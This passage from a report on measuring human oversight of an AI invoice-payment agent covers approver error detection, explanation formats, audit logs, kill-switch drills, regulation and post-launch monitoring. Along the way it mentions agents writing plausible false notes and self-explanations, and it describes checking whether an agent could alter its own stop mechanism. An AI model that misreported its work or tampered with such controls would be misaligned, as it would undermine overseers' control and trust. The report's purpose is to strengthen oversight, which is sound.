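This account fits most of the other results. Anyone can see a line cross a wall, but to check an argument about a logic question, the reader has to work through the question. In the 2025 experiment, a contradiction inside an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers from 83% to 70%. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Some of that gap may reflect differences between the people who chose to open sources and those who didn't,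 and 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which developers likewise described overseeing agents through spot checks and rules of thumb. The two bank account numbers therefore belong side by side on the approver's screen.

Making results easier to check doesn't help if the evidence comes from the agent's own account. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a technology firm to judge results from a web-browsing agent. Half of the results were wrong. A new screen listed each task's requirements, marked them as met or unmet, and linked them to the agent's screenshots.

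| | Usual log | New screen |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when people caught an error | 271 s | 230 s |
| Wrong results accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
| Right results rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Counts of wrong acceptances and rejections, calculated from the published averages, show that the small gain in accuracy came entirely from participants rejecting fewer correct results. They accepted just as many wrong results as before and were more confident about them. One likely reason is that the screen repeated the agent's claims, so a requirement got a green tick even when the agent was wrong to consider it met. With only 12 participants, all these differences are uncertain.

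Hossain and colleagues avoided this problem by taking the facts on their approval screens from software that records the agent's actions, rather than from the agent's own description of them. Volunteers answered 57% of comprehension questions correctly with the short description and 82% with the linked steps, and their confidence also matched their accuracy better with the steps. But in a separate test, the recording software failed to flag 13 of 120 violations, though it reported missing evidence in six of those cases. Hossain and colleagues therefore want a further study to test whether people notice deliberately wrong summaries.

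### Why satisfaction and readability are weak evidence

Companies often ask approvers whether they like an explanation. In the 2025 experiment, participants rated how well the AI justified its answers on a scale from 1 to 7. When answers came with an explanation but no sources, the average rating was almost the same for right answers (5.52) and wrong ones (5.51). In the beer-review experiment, 70% of people found the AI useful with expert-written explanations, compared with 57% when it showed only its confidence, but the explanations did not improve their decisions.

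A reader who is satisfied with an explanation may have missed an error in it. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that people who overlooked a flaw in an AI's reasoning trusted it almost as much as people who had read flawless reasoning. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites a study in which users took the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

Ease of use can mislead in the same way. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers found the short description the least demanding screen, with an average workload of 27 compared with 43 for the linked steps, but they also caught the fewest bad requests with it. Readability formulas mostly measure the lengths of words and sentences, so "Supplier matched by tax number" would score well even if the agent had used the supplier's name.

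*Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) compared people's preferences with their performance. Its 50 participants saw the same kinds of problem with an AI's reasoning in six formats, and some of the texts contained one planted error. Three of the formats were especially popular.

| Format | Chosen as best overall | Planted errors located | False alarms on correct reasoning |
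|---|---|---|---|
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 57.1% | 19.2% |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 95.5% | 7.7% |
| A series of smaller questions | 22% | 90.5% | 20.8% |

The most popular format was much worse for finding errors than the plain one. The rates for located errors and false alarms each come from fewer than 50 judgements, so the smaller differences may be due to chance. The formats also differed in length and wording, so their structure may not explain the whole gap.

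Ratings can still be useful. When Lim and colleagues asked which format made errors easiest to notice, more people chose plain reasoning than any other format, and it did perform best. In an earlier comparison of three designs by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people found the most errors with the design they liked most. A company can use specific questions like these to drop formats that nobody will read, then test the rest on real decisions.

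### Predicting the agent's next decision

A process owner needs to know what the agent will do with invoices it hasn't seen yet. Counterfactual simulatability is the degree to which an explanation of one decision helps someone predict the agent's decision in a changed case. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025), a model answers that dolphins swim because all aquatic animals swim, so the reader expects it to answer that starfish swim too. If it answers that they don't, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was right.

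*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase test. A predictor first sees a case, the model's answer and a changed version of the case, and guesses how the model will answer the changed version. The predictor then gets the explanation and guesses again.

gain = share predicted correctly with the explanation − share predicted correctly without it

Suppose the agent explains that it paid an invoice without a tax number because the supplier's name and address matched. Before and after reading this explanation, the process owner predicts what the agent will do with 40 altered invoices, such as one with a new address or one where a second supplier has the same name. If 24 predictions are right before the explanation and 32 after it, accuracy has risen by 20 percentage points. Some of that gain may come from thinking about the cases twice, so a second group should predict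 twice without an explanation.

Studies disagree on whether AI models' explanations help predict the models' behaviour. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations of themselves improved predictions in tests across seven subject areas. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five AI models as predictors and found no gain from two Qwen models' explanations. After the researchers trained the Qwen models to explain themselves, the explanations helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones worse. The trained models' claims about what would change their behaviour were confident and specific, but often wrong.

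The second study looked at mistakes and unusual behaviour, which may be harder for a model to explain than routine decisions. Process owners most need to anticipate these cases, so the 40 invoices should include some that resemble recent failures. The managers themselves should make the predictions, because an explanation that helps an AI model may not help a person. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports experiments in which both people and AI models made predictions.

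### Contesting a decision

For an invoice agent, the person affected is usually a supplier. In other processes, it may be a customer who is refused a refund or an employee whose expense claim the agent rejects. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that people contest decisions that have already been made, so advice on how to do better next time doesn't help them. If a person made the final decision after a recommendation from the agent, the employee also needs to know how that person used the recommendation.

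Suppose the agent rejects an employee's $180 hotel claim as a duplicate. The explanation "Submit each receipt only once" is clear and polite, but it doesn't help someone who stayed two nights. The employee needs to see both receipts and know which earlier claim the agent compared this one with. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) lists wrong facts about a person as one ground for contesting a decision. It finds that common explanation methods, including statements of what change would have reversed the decision, are of limited value for this.

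Even a good explanation achieves little if nobody will reconsider the claim. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) therefore treats explanation as one requirement alongside access to evidence, a place to appeal, clear standards and an effective remedy. To test all of these together, the company can give volunteers rejected claims, half of them wrongly rejected. Some volunteers get only the explanation, and others also get the receipts. The company then counts how many wrong rejections each group gets reversed, how many correct rejections it contests, and how long this takes. If volunteers make the correct argument but the appeal still fails, the appeal process is at fault.

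### A company's own test

The company can compare explanation formats for approvers as follows:

1. Choose two or three formats, such as the agent's usual note and a note with the bank accounts side by side, and include a version with no note.
2. Collect right and wrong invoices with known answers. For some of the wrong ones, attach a plausible but false note, because the agent will sometimes write one.
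3. For each approver, assign the formats to the invoices at random, so that every approver uses every format but never sees the same invoice twice.
4. Before the test, set the cost of each kind of mistake and the smallest improvement worth paying for.
5. For each format, report wrong invoices accepted, right invoices rejected and decision time separately.

The company needs about 120 wrong invoices per format to distinguish a detection rate of 70% from one of 85%. It needs more if only a few approvers take part, because one person's decisions tend to resemble each other. A test session with many wrong invoices can show which format is better, but the company still has to plant errors in the normal queue to measure the everyday detection rate.

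The company should also separate the results by type of error. A format that helps approvers notice wrong account codes might distract them from changed bank details. If wrong codes are much more common, the average detection rate would rise while the company became easier to defraud.

### One page for executives

A report to executives should contain only figures that could change a decision. For the invented company, it might look like this:

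| Figure | Estimate | 95% interval | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices right after review | 97.6% | 96.5% to 98.4% | Whether to review more or fewer invoices |
| Wrong payments among those nobody reviewed | 2.5% | 1.4% to 4.5% | Whether the agent may keep paying without review |
| Errors that approvers catch | 90% | 82% to 95% | Whether to change the approval screen or the workload |
| Cost of review | $10,000 a month | None, taken from the accounts | Whether the errors caught justify the cost |
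| Largest loss from one payment | $400,000 | None, a judgement | Where to set the agent's payment limit |

The intervals assume 100 planted errors and random samples of 1,000 final results and 400 unreviewed payments. The page omits the approval rate because, as *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) notes, a record of decisions alone doesn't show whether reviewers checked carefully or just rubber-stamped.

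The last row is there because an average can hide a rare, costly failure. Suppose a fraudster gets the agent to pay out $400,000 once in every 50,000 invoices, on average. At 10,000 invoices a month, there is an 82% chance that a given month contains no such payment. The report for such a month shows only the ordinary losses, about $24,000 from 240 wrong payments at $100 each. But the fraud adds an average of $80,000 a month, so the true average monthly loss is $104,000.

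Waiting for more data is a slow way to find this out. If n invoices pass without such a fraud, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. After six months, or 60,000 invoices, without one, the company could rule out only rates above about one in 20,000. At that rate, the fraud would cost $200,000 a month. A payment limit of $20,000 would cut the loss from each such payment to at most a twentieth. It would also cut the long-run cost in the example from $80,000 a month to $4,000, provided that the fraudster can't send more invoices to compensate.

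## Testing the record of who did and approved what

When a supplier disputes a payment, the company has to show who made it, who allowed it, what they knew and who can put it right, perhaps a year later and after some of the people have left. Averages don't help with this. The main evidence is the execution log, and the company can test in advance whether that log is good enough.

### Accountability in measurable terms

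An action is accountable, for the purpose of measurement, if the record correctly identifies:

- a named person who answers for it
- the authority under which the agent acted
- the information the approver saw
- the decision, with the reason given for it
- a way to correct the result, and someone who can order the correction

The company can report the share of actions that meet all five conditions. Counting filled fields is not enough, because the owner field may name someone who has left the company.

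Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (Infocomm Media Development Authority, 2026) recommends that companies using agents tie each agent's identity to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. In a dispute, a department is too vague and a supervising agent can't be held accountable, so the record should identify a person.

The record may have to lead to several people. In one of IMDA's case studies, the accounting firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility for an agent that drafts reports. A "use case owner" answers for whether the agent should do this work and whether people oversee it properly. A risk team advises on controls, the developers answer for the design and monitoring, and the users check each draft. If the invented company did the same, the person responsible for a wrong payment would depend on whether the fault lay in the task, the software or the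 approval.

Authority is harder to record because it often passes through several hands. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, describes a person who delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to a second agent, which calls a tool. Existing permission software typically keeps only the last caller. Tallam instead calculates the authority of the whole chain:

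effective authority = C₁ ∩ C₂ ∩ … ∩ Cₙ

Each C is the set of actions that one member of the chain may take under unexpired permissions. The symbol ∩ means that only actions in every set count.

Suppose the finance director may approve payments up to $50,000 and lets the invoice agent pay existing suppliers up to $20,000. The agent uses a payment tool whose bank login allows payments of up to $100,000 to anyone. The agent's effective authority is still limited to paying existing suppliers up to $20,000. If the log recorded only the tool's permissions, a $30,000 payment to a stranger would look authorised.

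Another of IMDA's cases comes from Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company with a payroll agent. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential, and the system logs both blocked and completed actions. An auditor can therefore see what the agent was allowed to do that month, even if the limits have since changed.

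Correcting a result may also require someone to cover the loss. Fortune (2026) reports on researchers, some from Microsoft Research and Google DeepMind, who argue that nobody is currently obliged to compensate a user whose agent loses money. They propose a standard modelled on escrow, insurance and clearing houses. Their view is too pessimistic for an ordinary invoice. If the agent pays the wrong firm, the company normally still owes the right one. The company's contract with the software supplier largely determines whether it can recover its own loss, and IMDA advises companies to clarify such obligations there.

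### The record of one disputed payment

The companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) advises developers to log an agent's inputs, tool calls, outputs and their outcomes, along with its written reasoning and the plans it rejected. Accountability also requires a record of the approval. The table shows what the invented company's log might contain for the $4,800 the company owed Northgate Cleaning but paid to Northgate Catering.

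| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Invoice | $4,800, no tax number, received 16 March at 09:02, copy stored |
| Agent | Invoice agent, version 3.2, own login, acting for the payables department |
| Owner | Head of payables |
| Authority | Finance director's delegation of 2 January: existing suppliers, up to $20,000 |
| Tool calls | Search by name found Northgate Catering and Northgate Cleaning |
| Proposal | Pay Northgate Catering, account ending 9026, low confidence |
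| Shown to approver | Supplier, amount and the note "matched by name" |
| Decision | Approved by Ana Ruiz at 09:31:16, six seconds after she opened it |
| Reason for decision | Empty |
| Effect | Bank transfer at 09:31:40, receipt stored |
| Correction | Complaint 30 March, right firm paid 31 March, money recovered 6 April, ordered by the head of payables |

An outsider can tell from this that the agent's search found the right supplier but the agent chose the other one. Ruiz approved the payment quickly, but her screen didn't show the second supplier or the two bank accounts. Without the row on what she saw, an outsider might conclude that the agent gave a fair warning and a careless clerk ignored it.

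The log should store documents as they were when the approver saw them. If someone updates Northgate Catering's bank account in June, anyone who checks an earlier approval in July through a link to the live supplier record will see the new account, not the old one. The empty reason field is also a gap, but if approvers had to write a reason for each of 2,000 invoices a month, they would probably just type "OK". IMDA suggests written justifications for high-risk actions only.

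A company can measure the log's completeness by comparing it with a record the agent doesn't write, such as the bank statement. Every payment on the statement should have a log entry. The company can then check whether each entry has every required field. If each of ten fields is present in 98% of entries, and the gaps are independent, only about 82% of entries have all ten.

The log also needs protection against later changes. One common method adds to each entry a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the entry and the previous hash:

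hᵢ = H(entryᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

If someone later changes Ruiz's decision from "approved" to "rejected", the stored hashes no longer match from that entry on. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate them all, so the company should regularly store the latest hash with an outside party. The hashes only protect what the software wrote, and can't show that an entry was true or that the software recorded every action. Bengio and colleagues add that logs can become targets for attackers because they may contain sensitive data.

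### Who acted and why

Attribution, or establishing who took an action, depends mainly on logins and credentials. If the invoice agent worked through Ruiz's account, the log would list her as both preparing and approving the payment, and nobody could tell her work from the agent's. Bengio and colleagues describe proposals under which an agent proves its own identity and whom it acts for. IMDA likewise wants the record to distinguish an agent acting independently from one acting for a particular user.

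To test attribution, the company can give an outsider the complete log entries for 50 actions by the agent and 50 by staff in the same accounting system, and ask whether the agent or staff took each action. Any action the outsider can't attribute, or attributes wrongly, points to a shared login or a missing field.

Confirming the reason for an action takes evidence beyond the log. The company can test an agent's stated reason by rerunning the case with changed inputs, but it can't test Ruiz's reason this way. If she had written "checked the supplier's details", the log could contradict that claim by showing that she opened no documents in those six seconds, but it couldn't confirm a more plausible reason.

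"Ruiz approved it" correctly answers who accepted the payment. A company that also treats the approval as the cause of the error will fix the wrong thing. It will send Ruiz on a training course and leave the screen unchanged for the next clerk.

### Rebuilding past cases from the log

Bengio and colleagues define auditability as the ability of authorised people to reconstruct and verify what an agent decided and did. A company can test this directly:

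1. Draw 100 past cases at random. Draw a separate sample of disputed cases, because only about two in every 100 of the invented company's invoices end up wrong.
2. Give the log to someone outside the team, such as an auditor from another division, who may not ask the team or the agent anything.
3. Have the auditor answer the same questions about each case: what the agent did, under whose authority, what the approver saw and decided, what happened to the money, and who could correct it. "Can't tell" is an allowed answer.
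4. Compare the answers with independent evidence, and count a case as rebuilt only if every answer is right.
5. Report the share rebuilt, the median time and the slowest tenth, and the field responsible for each failure.

Bank statements and suppliers' letters show where the money went, but independent evidence of what was on a clerk's screen is harder to get, because nobody will remember it months later. One solution is for an observer to note the details of some cases as they happen, and for the company to mix these cases into the sample several months later.

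Suppose the auditor rebuilds 71 of the 100 random cases. The 95% interval for the true share runs from about 61% to 79%. The failures have these causes:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Log didn't store what the approver saw | 14 |
| Supplier record had changed and no copy existed | 8 |
| Log didn't show who had delegated the authority | 5 |
| All fields present, but the auditor drew the wrong conclusion | 2 |

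Storing a copy of the approver's screen could raise the result to 85 at most, and is probably cheap. The last two cases matter even though they are few, because an auditor who confidently reconstructs the wrong story may accuse the wrong person, while one who can't tell what happened will keep looking. A second auditor should therefore repeat some of the cases independently, as with any grading by people.

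Tallam ran a technical version of this test on the core of the proposed permission software. The evidence could be reconstructed in every trial, and the protection against tampering worked as designed. The trials used Tallam's own reference implementation, and a test with live agents remains to be done. They show that software can produce records from which its decisions can be recovered, but a company's records also involve emails, changed supplier files and fields that clerks leave empty.

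The failure-tracing study by Chen and colleagues wasn't a reconstruction test, but it also supports storing the agents' inputs along with their outputs.

### Stopping the agent and undoing its work

A record can show that somebody was in charge of an agent without showing that they could have intervened. Bengio and colleagues use "interruptibility" to mean people's ability to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent safely at any point, by means the agent can't tamper with. A company can measure interruptibility with drills.

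The time to stop should run from the first alarm to the agent's last effect on the outside world. Suppose the invented agent pays each working day's unreviewed invoices in one batch of about 364, which takes about 18 minutes at 20 a minute. In a drill, the alarm takes seven minutes to reach anyone, finding a person allowed to give the stop order takes another eleven, and the software halts within one minute of the order. Stopping the agent therefore takes about 19 minutes, by which time it has paid the whole batch.

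Letting the person who receives the alarm give the order would cut the total time to eight minutes and keep 204 of the 364 payments in the bank. Slowing the batch down would also help, and suppliers would still get their money on the day they expect it. A faster switch would make little difference.

The drill should use a copy of the system that can't move money, and some drills should be held in the evening or during holidays. The company should also check that any helper agents and scheduled jobs have stopped. It should then restart the agent to check for duplicate payments, because an agent interrupted between sending a payment and recording it may send the payment again.

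Two further drills test the design of the controls. In the first, the company can disconnect the approval service and confirm that no payment goes out, since IMDA recommends refusing actions by default when the approval system fails or no supervisor is reachable. In the second, it can check whether the agent could change the stop mechanism using its own login. According to Bengio and colleagues, IMDA advises running the kill switch for the open-source agent OpenClaw on a separate system that the agent can't alter.

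Stopping everything is often excessive. Tallam lists six other responses: pausing the agent, escalating to a person, narrowing the agent's permissions, modifying the action, deferring it, or rolling back a completed one. For example, if a problem affects only new suppliers, removing the agent's permission to pay them may be enough. The company should rehearse each response it relies on.

For actions that have already happened, the basic measure is

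reversal rate = wrong actions fully undone / wrong actions found

The company should calculate the recovery rate by number and by value. If it finds 40 wrong payments and recovers 34, the rate by number is 85%. But if the 40 payments totaled $75,000 and the six it didn't recover totaled $60,000, the rate by value is only 20%.

A payment is fully undone only if the accounting records are also corrected. If the caterer returns the $4,800 but the cleaning firm's invoice is still marked "paid", the cleaning firm will keep waiting for its money. Bengio and colleagues mention a proposal from Google Cloud to bundle an agent's actions so that people can reverse them together. This works for ledger entries and supplier records, but reversing the bank transfer still depends on the bank and the caterer.

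### What the law and official guidance ask

The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists uses that can make a system high-risk, including selecting job applicants, evaluating workers and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. Paying suppliers isn't on the list, so an ordinary invoice agent is probably not high-risk. But IMDA suggests using data analytics to find approvers whose decisions differ sharply from the norm. If a European company used an AI system for this, the system might count as evaluating workers.

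A 2026 amending law, the Omnibus, postponed the duties for high-risk AI. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that they now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Article 86, on explanations, is in a different chapter from the articles on logging and oversight, so a company should check that article's starting date separately.

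Singapore's documents are voluntary. IMDA calls its framework a living document that gives companies emerging best practices. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the financial regulator, published a framework called SAFR (Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime) in July 2026. Fintech News Singapore says it is aimed at agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments or approving credit. SAFR places a checkpoint between every decision by an agent and its execution. But the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that SAFR is neither regulatory guidance nor a statement of what MAS expects from banks. According to The Business Times, MAS also has guidelines on AI risk management, in which it urges financial institutions to apply controls in proportion to their risks.

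The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* in 2023 and began an initiative on standards for AI agents in 2026. *ISO/IEC 42001* (2023) is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, and companies can seek certification against it.

| Document | Duty or recommendation | Measurable threshold |
|---|---|---|
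| AI Act, Article 12 | High-risk systems can log events automatically throughout their lifetime | No share of events or cases |
| AI Act, Article 14 | People can understand, override and stop a high-risk system | Two people must confirm certain biometric identifications; no maximum stop time |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Companies using high-risk systems give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, and keep the logs | Logs kept for at least six months |
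| AI Act, Article 86 | People seriously affected by decisions based on most Annex III systems can get an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | None for the quality of the explanation |
| IMDA | Track how often approvers reject or change actions, and how fast they respond | No figure for either |
| SAFR | Declare, authorise and assess each action before execution | None that binds a bank |
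| NIST framework | Review performance and risk thresholds before deployment, and assign responsibility for switching systems off | Left to the organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Assign roles, and log events at least while the system is in use | No share of cases that the log must cover |

So even a company with a high-risk system could meet the six-month rule with logs that nobody can use to reconstruct a case. The company has to set its own targets for reconstruction and stop times. Six months is also short for payment records, since suppliers can raise disputes later and accounting rules often require companies to keep these records for years.

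### Blame without control

Ruiz's name is the clearest item in the Northgate record. The agent can't be fired, the developers work for another firm, and the finance director signed a general delegation months earlier. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. She argues that the human operator of an automated system can end up protecting the system and its makers by taking the blame for a failure the operator had little power to prevent.

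Better logging could make this worse, because without a complete log nobody could have shown that Ruiz took six seconds. Workload also matters. Reviewing 2,000 invoices at five minutes each takes 167 hours, about a month's full-time work for one person. If Ruiz is the only approver and has other duties, the company has made her choose between reading quickly and paying suppliers late.

Removing her name would leave the cleaning firm with nobody to call and the company with no way to find out whose screen was inadequate. That is a good reason to record who approved a payment, but it doesn't follow that this person should bear the consequences.

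A stronger reply is to record the approver's control as carefully as the approver's name. Before holding Ruiz responsible for a missed error, the company should be able to answer yes to four questions:

- Did her screen show what she needed to recognise the error?
- Did her workload leave enough time to look?
- Would a refusal have stopped the payment, without a penalty for her?
- Do tests with planted errors show that people in her position usually catch errors of this kind?

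In the Northgate case, the log is enough to answer the first question, and the answer is no. It shows that she spent six seconds on the screen, but also that another minute there would not have revealed the second supplier. She could have opened the invoice and the supplier list herself, but whether the company could fairly expect her to do so depends on the answers to the other three questions.

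Ben Green goes further in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argues that people often can't perform the oversight that such policies assign to them, and that the policies can make faulty systems seem acceptable. He proposes that public agencies justify using an algorithm, and show that the proposed oversight works, before they adopt it. At the invented company, the head of payables would then answer for the approval process, and Ruiz only for decisions that she had a fair chance to get right. PwC divides responsibility in a similar way, since its use case owner remains accountable for ensuring appropriate human oversight.

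These replies seem right, but they depend on who controls the evidence. The employer decides what the log stores, and a manager who wants to blame a clerk has little reason to pay for copies of the clerk's screen. Approvers should therefore be able to see their own records and add comments. The auditor who rebuilds cases should also report to someone other than the head of payables.

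## Monitoring quality after launch

A test before launch measures how one version of the agent handles one set of invoices, and both can change afterwards. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also points out that nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions a flexible agent might take. The invented company therefore needs to keep estimating how many payments go wrong, including those that no approver sees.

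### Sampling the payments nobody reviewed

The agent pays 8,000 invoices a month without review. Unless someone checks a sample of them, the company learns of an error only when somebody complains. Suppliers will usually call if they haven't been paid, but they may not report being paid twice, and they can't see when the company records a bill under the wrong account.

Suppose the month's 200 unreviewed errors consist of 100 payments to the wrong firm or for too little, 60 duplicates or overpayments, and 40 entries under the wrong account. If suppliers complain about 70 of the first group, 6 of the second and none of the third, the company learns of 76 errors. Dividing by 8,000 invoices gives an error rate of about 1%, less than half the true 2.5%. If suppliers also make 14 unfounded complaints and the company divides the 76 errors by all 90 complaints instead, the rate is 84%.

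A random sample avoids this bias because every invoice is equally likely to be checked, but most checks find no errors. A risk-weighted sample includes more of the invoices that are likely to contain errors. The 3,000 unreviewed invoices with the lowest confidence scores contain 120 of the 200 errors, and the other 5,000 contain 80.

| Source of cases | Errors found, on average | Apparent error rate | Corrected error rate |
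|---|---|---|---|
| 400 invoices at random | 10 | 2.5% | No correction needed |
| 300 with lower confidence, 100 with higher | 13.6 | 3.4% | 2.5% |
| Complaints | 76 | 1% or 84% | Unknown |

To correct the risk-weighted figure, the company divides each error it finds by the invoice's chance of being sampled. It checked one in 10 of the lower-confidence invoices and one in 50 of the high-confidence ones, so the estimate is 12 × 10 + 1.6 × 50 = 200 errors. This estimate is somewhat less precise than one from a random sample of the same size, because each error found among the high-confidence invoices counts as 50. The standard error, a measure of how far chance typically moves an estimate, is about 71 errors instead of 62. If the company never checks the high-confidence invoices, no correction can account for their errors.

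Complaints would need the same correction, but the company doesn't know how likely an error is to lead to a complaint, and that likelihood can change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that conducts live job interviews for the recruitment firm micro1. They compared support tickets about interviews with tickets about technical problems, which came from the same users through the same system. The ratio of interview tickets to technical tickets fell by about 10% a month. Using the ratio removes effects common to both, such as growth in the number of users. It can't rule out that applicants became less inclined to report a bad interview, so Zhang and Esposito treat the fall only as evidence of the direction of change.

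Random checks can also adjust the review threshold automatically. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, set a target α for the share of the agent's errors that escape review. At the invented company, this share is 200 of 600, or 33%. Their simplest method reviews every case below the confidence threshold and a random share γ of the rest. After each error that a reviewer finds, the threshold moves:

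change in threshold = η × (1 − π − α) / π

Here π is the case's chance of being reviewed, which is 1 below the threshold and γ above it, and η sets the step size. With α = 30%, γ = 5% and η = 0.01, an error in the approver's queue lowers the threshold by 0.003, on a scale from 0 to 1. An error found by a spot check raises it by 0.13, because it represents about 20 errors among the high-confidence cases.

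This method works whatever causes the errors, but slowly if errors are rare. The share of errors that escape review differs from the target by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where n is the expected number of errors so far. At 600 errors a month, this limit is 20 percentage points after one month and less than two after a year. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that the reviewer corrects every error. Tests with planted errors would have to confirm this.

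### Setting an alarm

A random sample of 400 contains 10 errors on average, but chance alone will often produce 12 or 13, so the company needs to decide in advance how many would be alarming. The Poisson formula, a standard approximation for counts of rare events, gives the chance of finding at least 16:

P(X ≥ 16) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λˣ / x!, summed from x = 0 to 15

Here λ is the average number of errors in such a sample.

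| True error rate | Average errors in 400 checks | Chance of 16 or more |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 10 | 5% |
| 3.5% | 14 | 33% |
| 5% | 20 | 84% |
| 7.5% | 30 | More than 99% |

An alarm set at 16 has a false alarm rate of about 5%, and if the error rate doubles, it has an 84% chance of going off in the first month. Lowering the threshold to 14 would raise that chance to 93%, but it would also raise the false alarm rate to 14%.

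Even with a 5% chance of a false alarm each month, the company has a 45% chance of at least one in a year. A sensible first response to an alarm is to check another 400 random invoices and send more invoices to the approver until that check is finished. At $5 a check, the monthly sample costs $2,000. If the error rate doubled, wrong payments would rise by $20,000 a month.

Even if 300 checks found no errors, the error rate could be about 3/300, or 1%, which is 80 wrong payments a month.

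An overall alarm can also miss a serious problem in a small group. Suppose 300 of the unreviewed invoices are in foreign currencies, and their error rate rises from 2.5% to 16%. That adds about 40 wrong payments but only two errors to the average sample, so the chance of an alarm rises only from 5% to 16%. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), which deals with regulated work such as auditing, therefore tracks variation within categories as well as averages, and ranks failures by severity. The company in the example could draw a separate sample from each group in which errors would be expensive.

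### How quickly a result goes out of date

micro1's reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews between March and August 2026, in roughly fortnightly batches. They checked nine aspects, such as pauses, interruptions and sound quality. Zhang and Esposito compared the scores with the log of changes to the agent's software.

The log contained three changes to the live agent that could affect its behaviour. But the largest shift in the scores came in late May, seven weeks after the most recent change. Someone may have changed a setting without logging it, the supplier may have updated the model without changing its name, or the agent may have been interviewing different applicants. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

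Zhang and Esposito used such movements to estimate how long a test result remains useful. If quality drifts at random, the variance of the company's estimate grows steadily:

variance after h weeks = P + q × h

P is the variance just after the last test, and q is the variance each week adds. For the interview agent, it took about five weeks for the uncertainty to reach the size of the largest change seen around a software release. The 95% interval runs from one to 21 weeks, so this is only a rough guide, even for this agent.

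They also derive an approximate best interval between tests:

h* = √(2c / (κ × q))

Here c is the cost of a test, and κ (not the agreement measure kappa) is the cost of each unit of uncertainty. If q is four times as large, the company should test twice as often. The formula treats drift as gradual, but most of the change in the interview scores came in a few jumps. A jump can happen the day after a test, so the invented company should spread its 400 checks over the month instead of doing them all on the last day.

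### Agreement between the people who check

Errors in the checking can look like changes in the agent. Suppose two people check the same 1,000 invoices. Each flags 30 of them, or 3%, and their verdicts agree on 96%. That sounds reassuring, but they both flagged only 10 invoices, and each flagged 20 that the other accepted. Cohen's kappa compares their agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

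κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two people who each flagged a random 3% would agree on 0.03² + 0.97² = 94.18% of the invoices. Kappa is therefore (0.96 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or only about 0.31.

Jarmak notes that two graders who pass everything agree 100% of the time, but their kappa is undefined because expected agreement is also 100%. Kappa also depends on how common each verdict is, so values from samples with different error rates aren't directly comparable. To improve agreement, Jarmak recommends that experts label the same cases independently, discuss their disagreements, rewrite the definitions and try again on new cases. In one study Jarmak cites, six annotators repeated this until they reached a kappa of 0.88.

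Differences in strictness are especially misleading when the reviewers change. A second reviewer joined micro1's project in May and scored the same batches 0.79 standard deviations lower than the first. The raw average showed almost no improvement over the whole period (0.002 standard deviations a month), but there was a clear improvement (0.10 a month) after Zhang and Esposito adjusted for differences between the reviewers.

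The second reviewer was stricter on some aspects, but he flagged critical failures in 2.0% of interviews, compared with the first reviewer's 5.0%. The two mostly agreed on events, such as whether the video froze, and disagreed on matters of degree, such as whether a pause was too long. A single correction for strictness would therefore have been wrong for most of the nine aspects. Zhang and Esposito recommend keeping at least one reviewer across all batches and having two reviewers score part of each batch, so the company can measure their differences before it reports a trend.

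### Calibrating an AI grader

An AI grader could check all 8,000 payments, but the share it flags isn't the error rate. Adapted to errors, the formula in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) is

flagged share = e × s + (1 − e) × f

where e is the true error rate, s the share of wrong payments that the grader flags, and f the share of right payments that it flags by mistake. Suppose the grader catches 80% of the wrong payments.

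| Situation | True error rate | Right payments flagged | Share of all payments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2.5% | 3% | 4.9% |
| The agent gets worse | 5% | 3% | 6.9% |
| The grader gets stricter | 2.5% | 5% | 6.9% |

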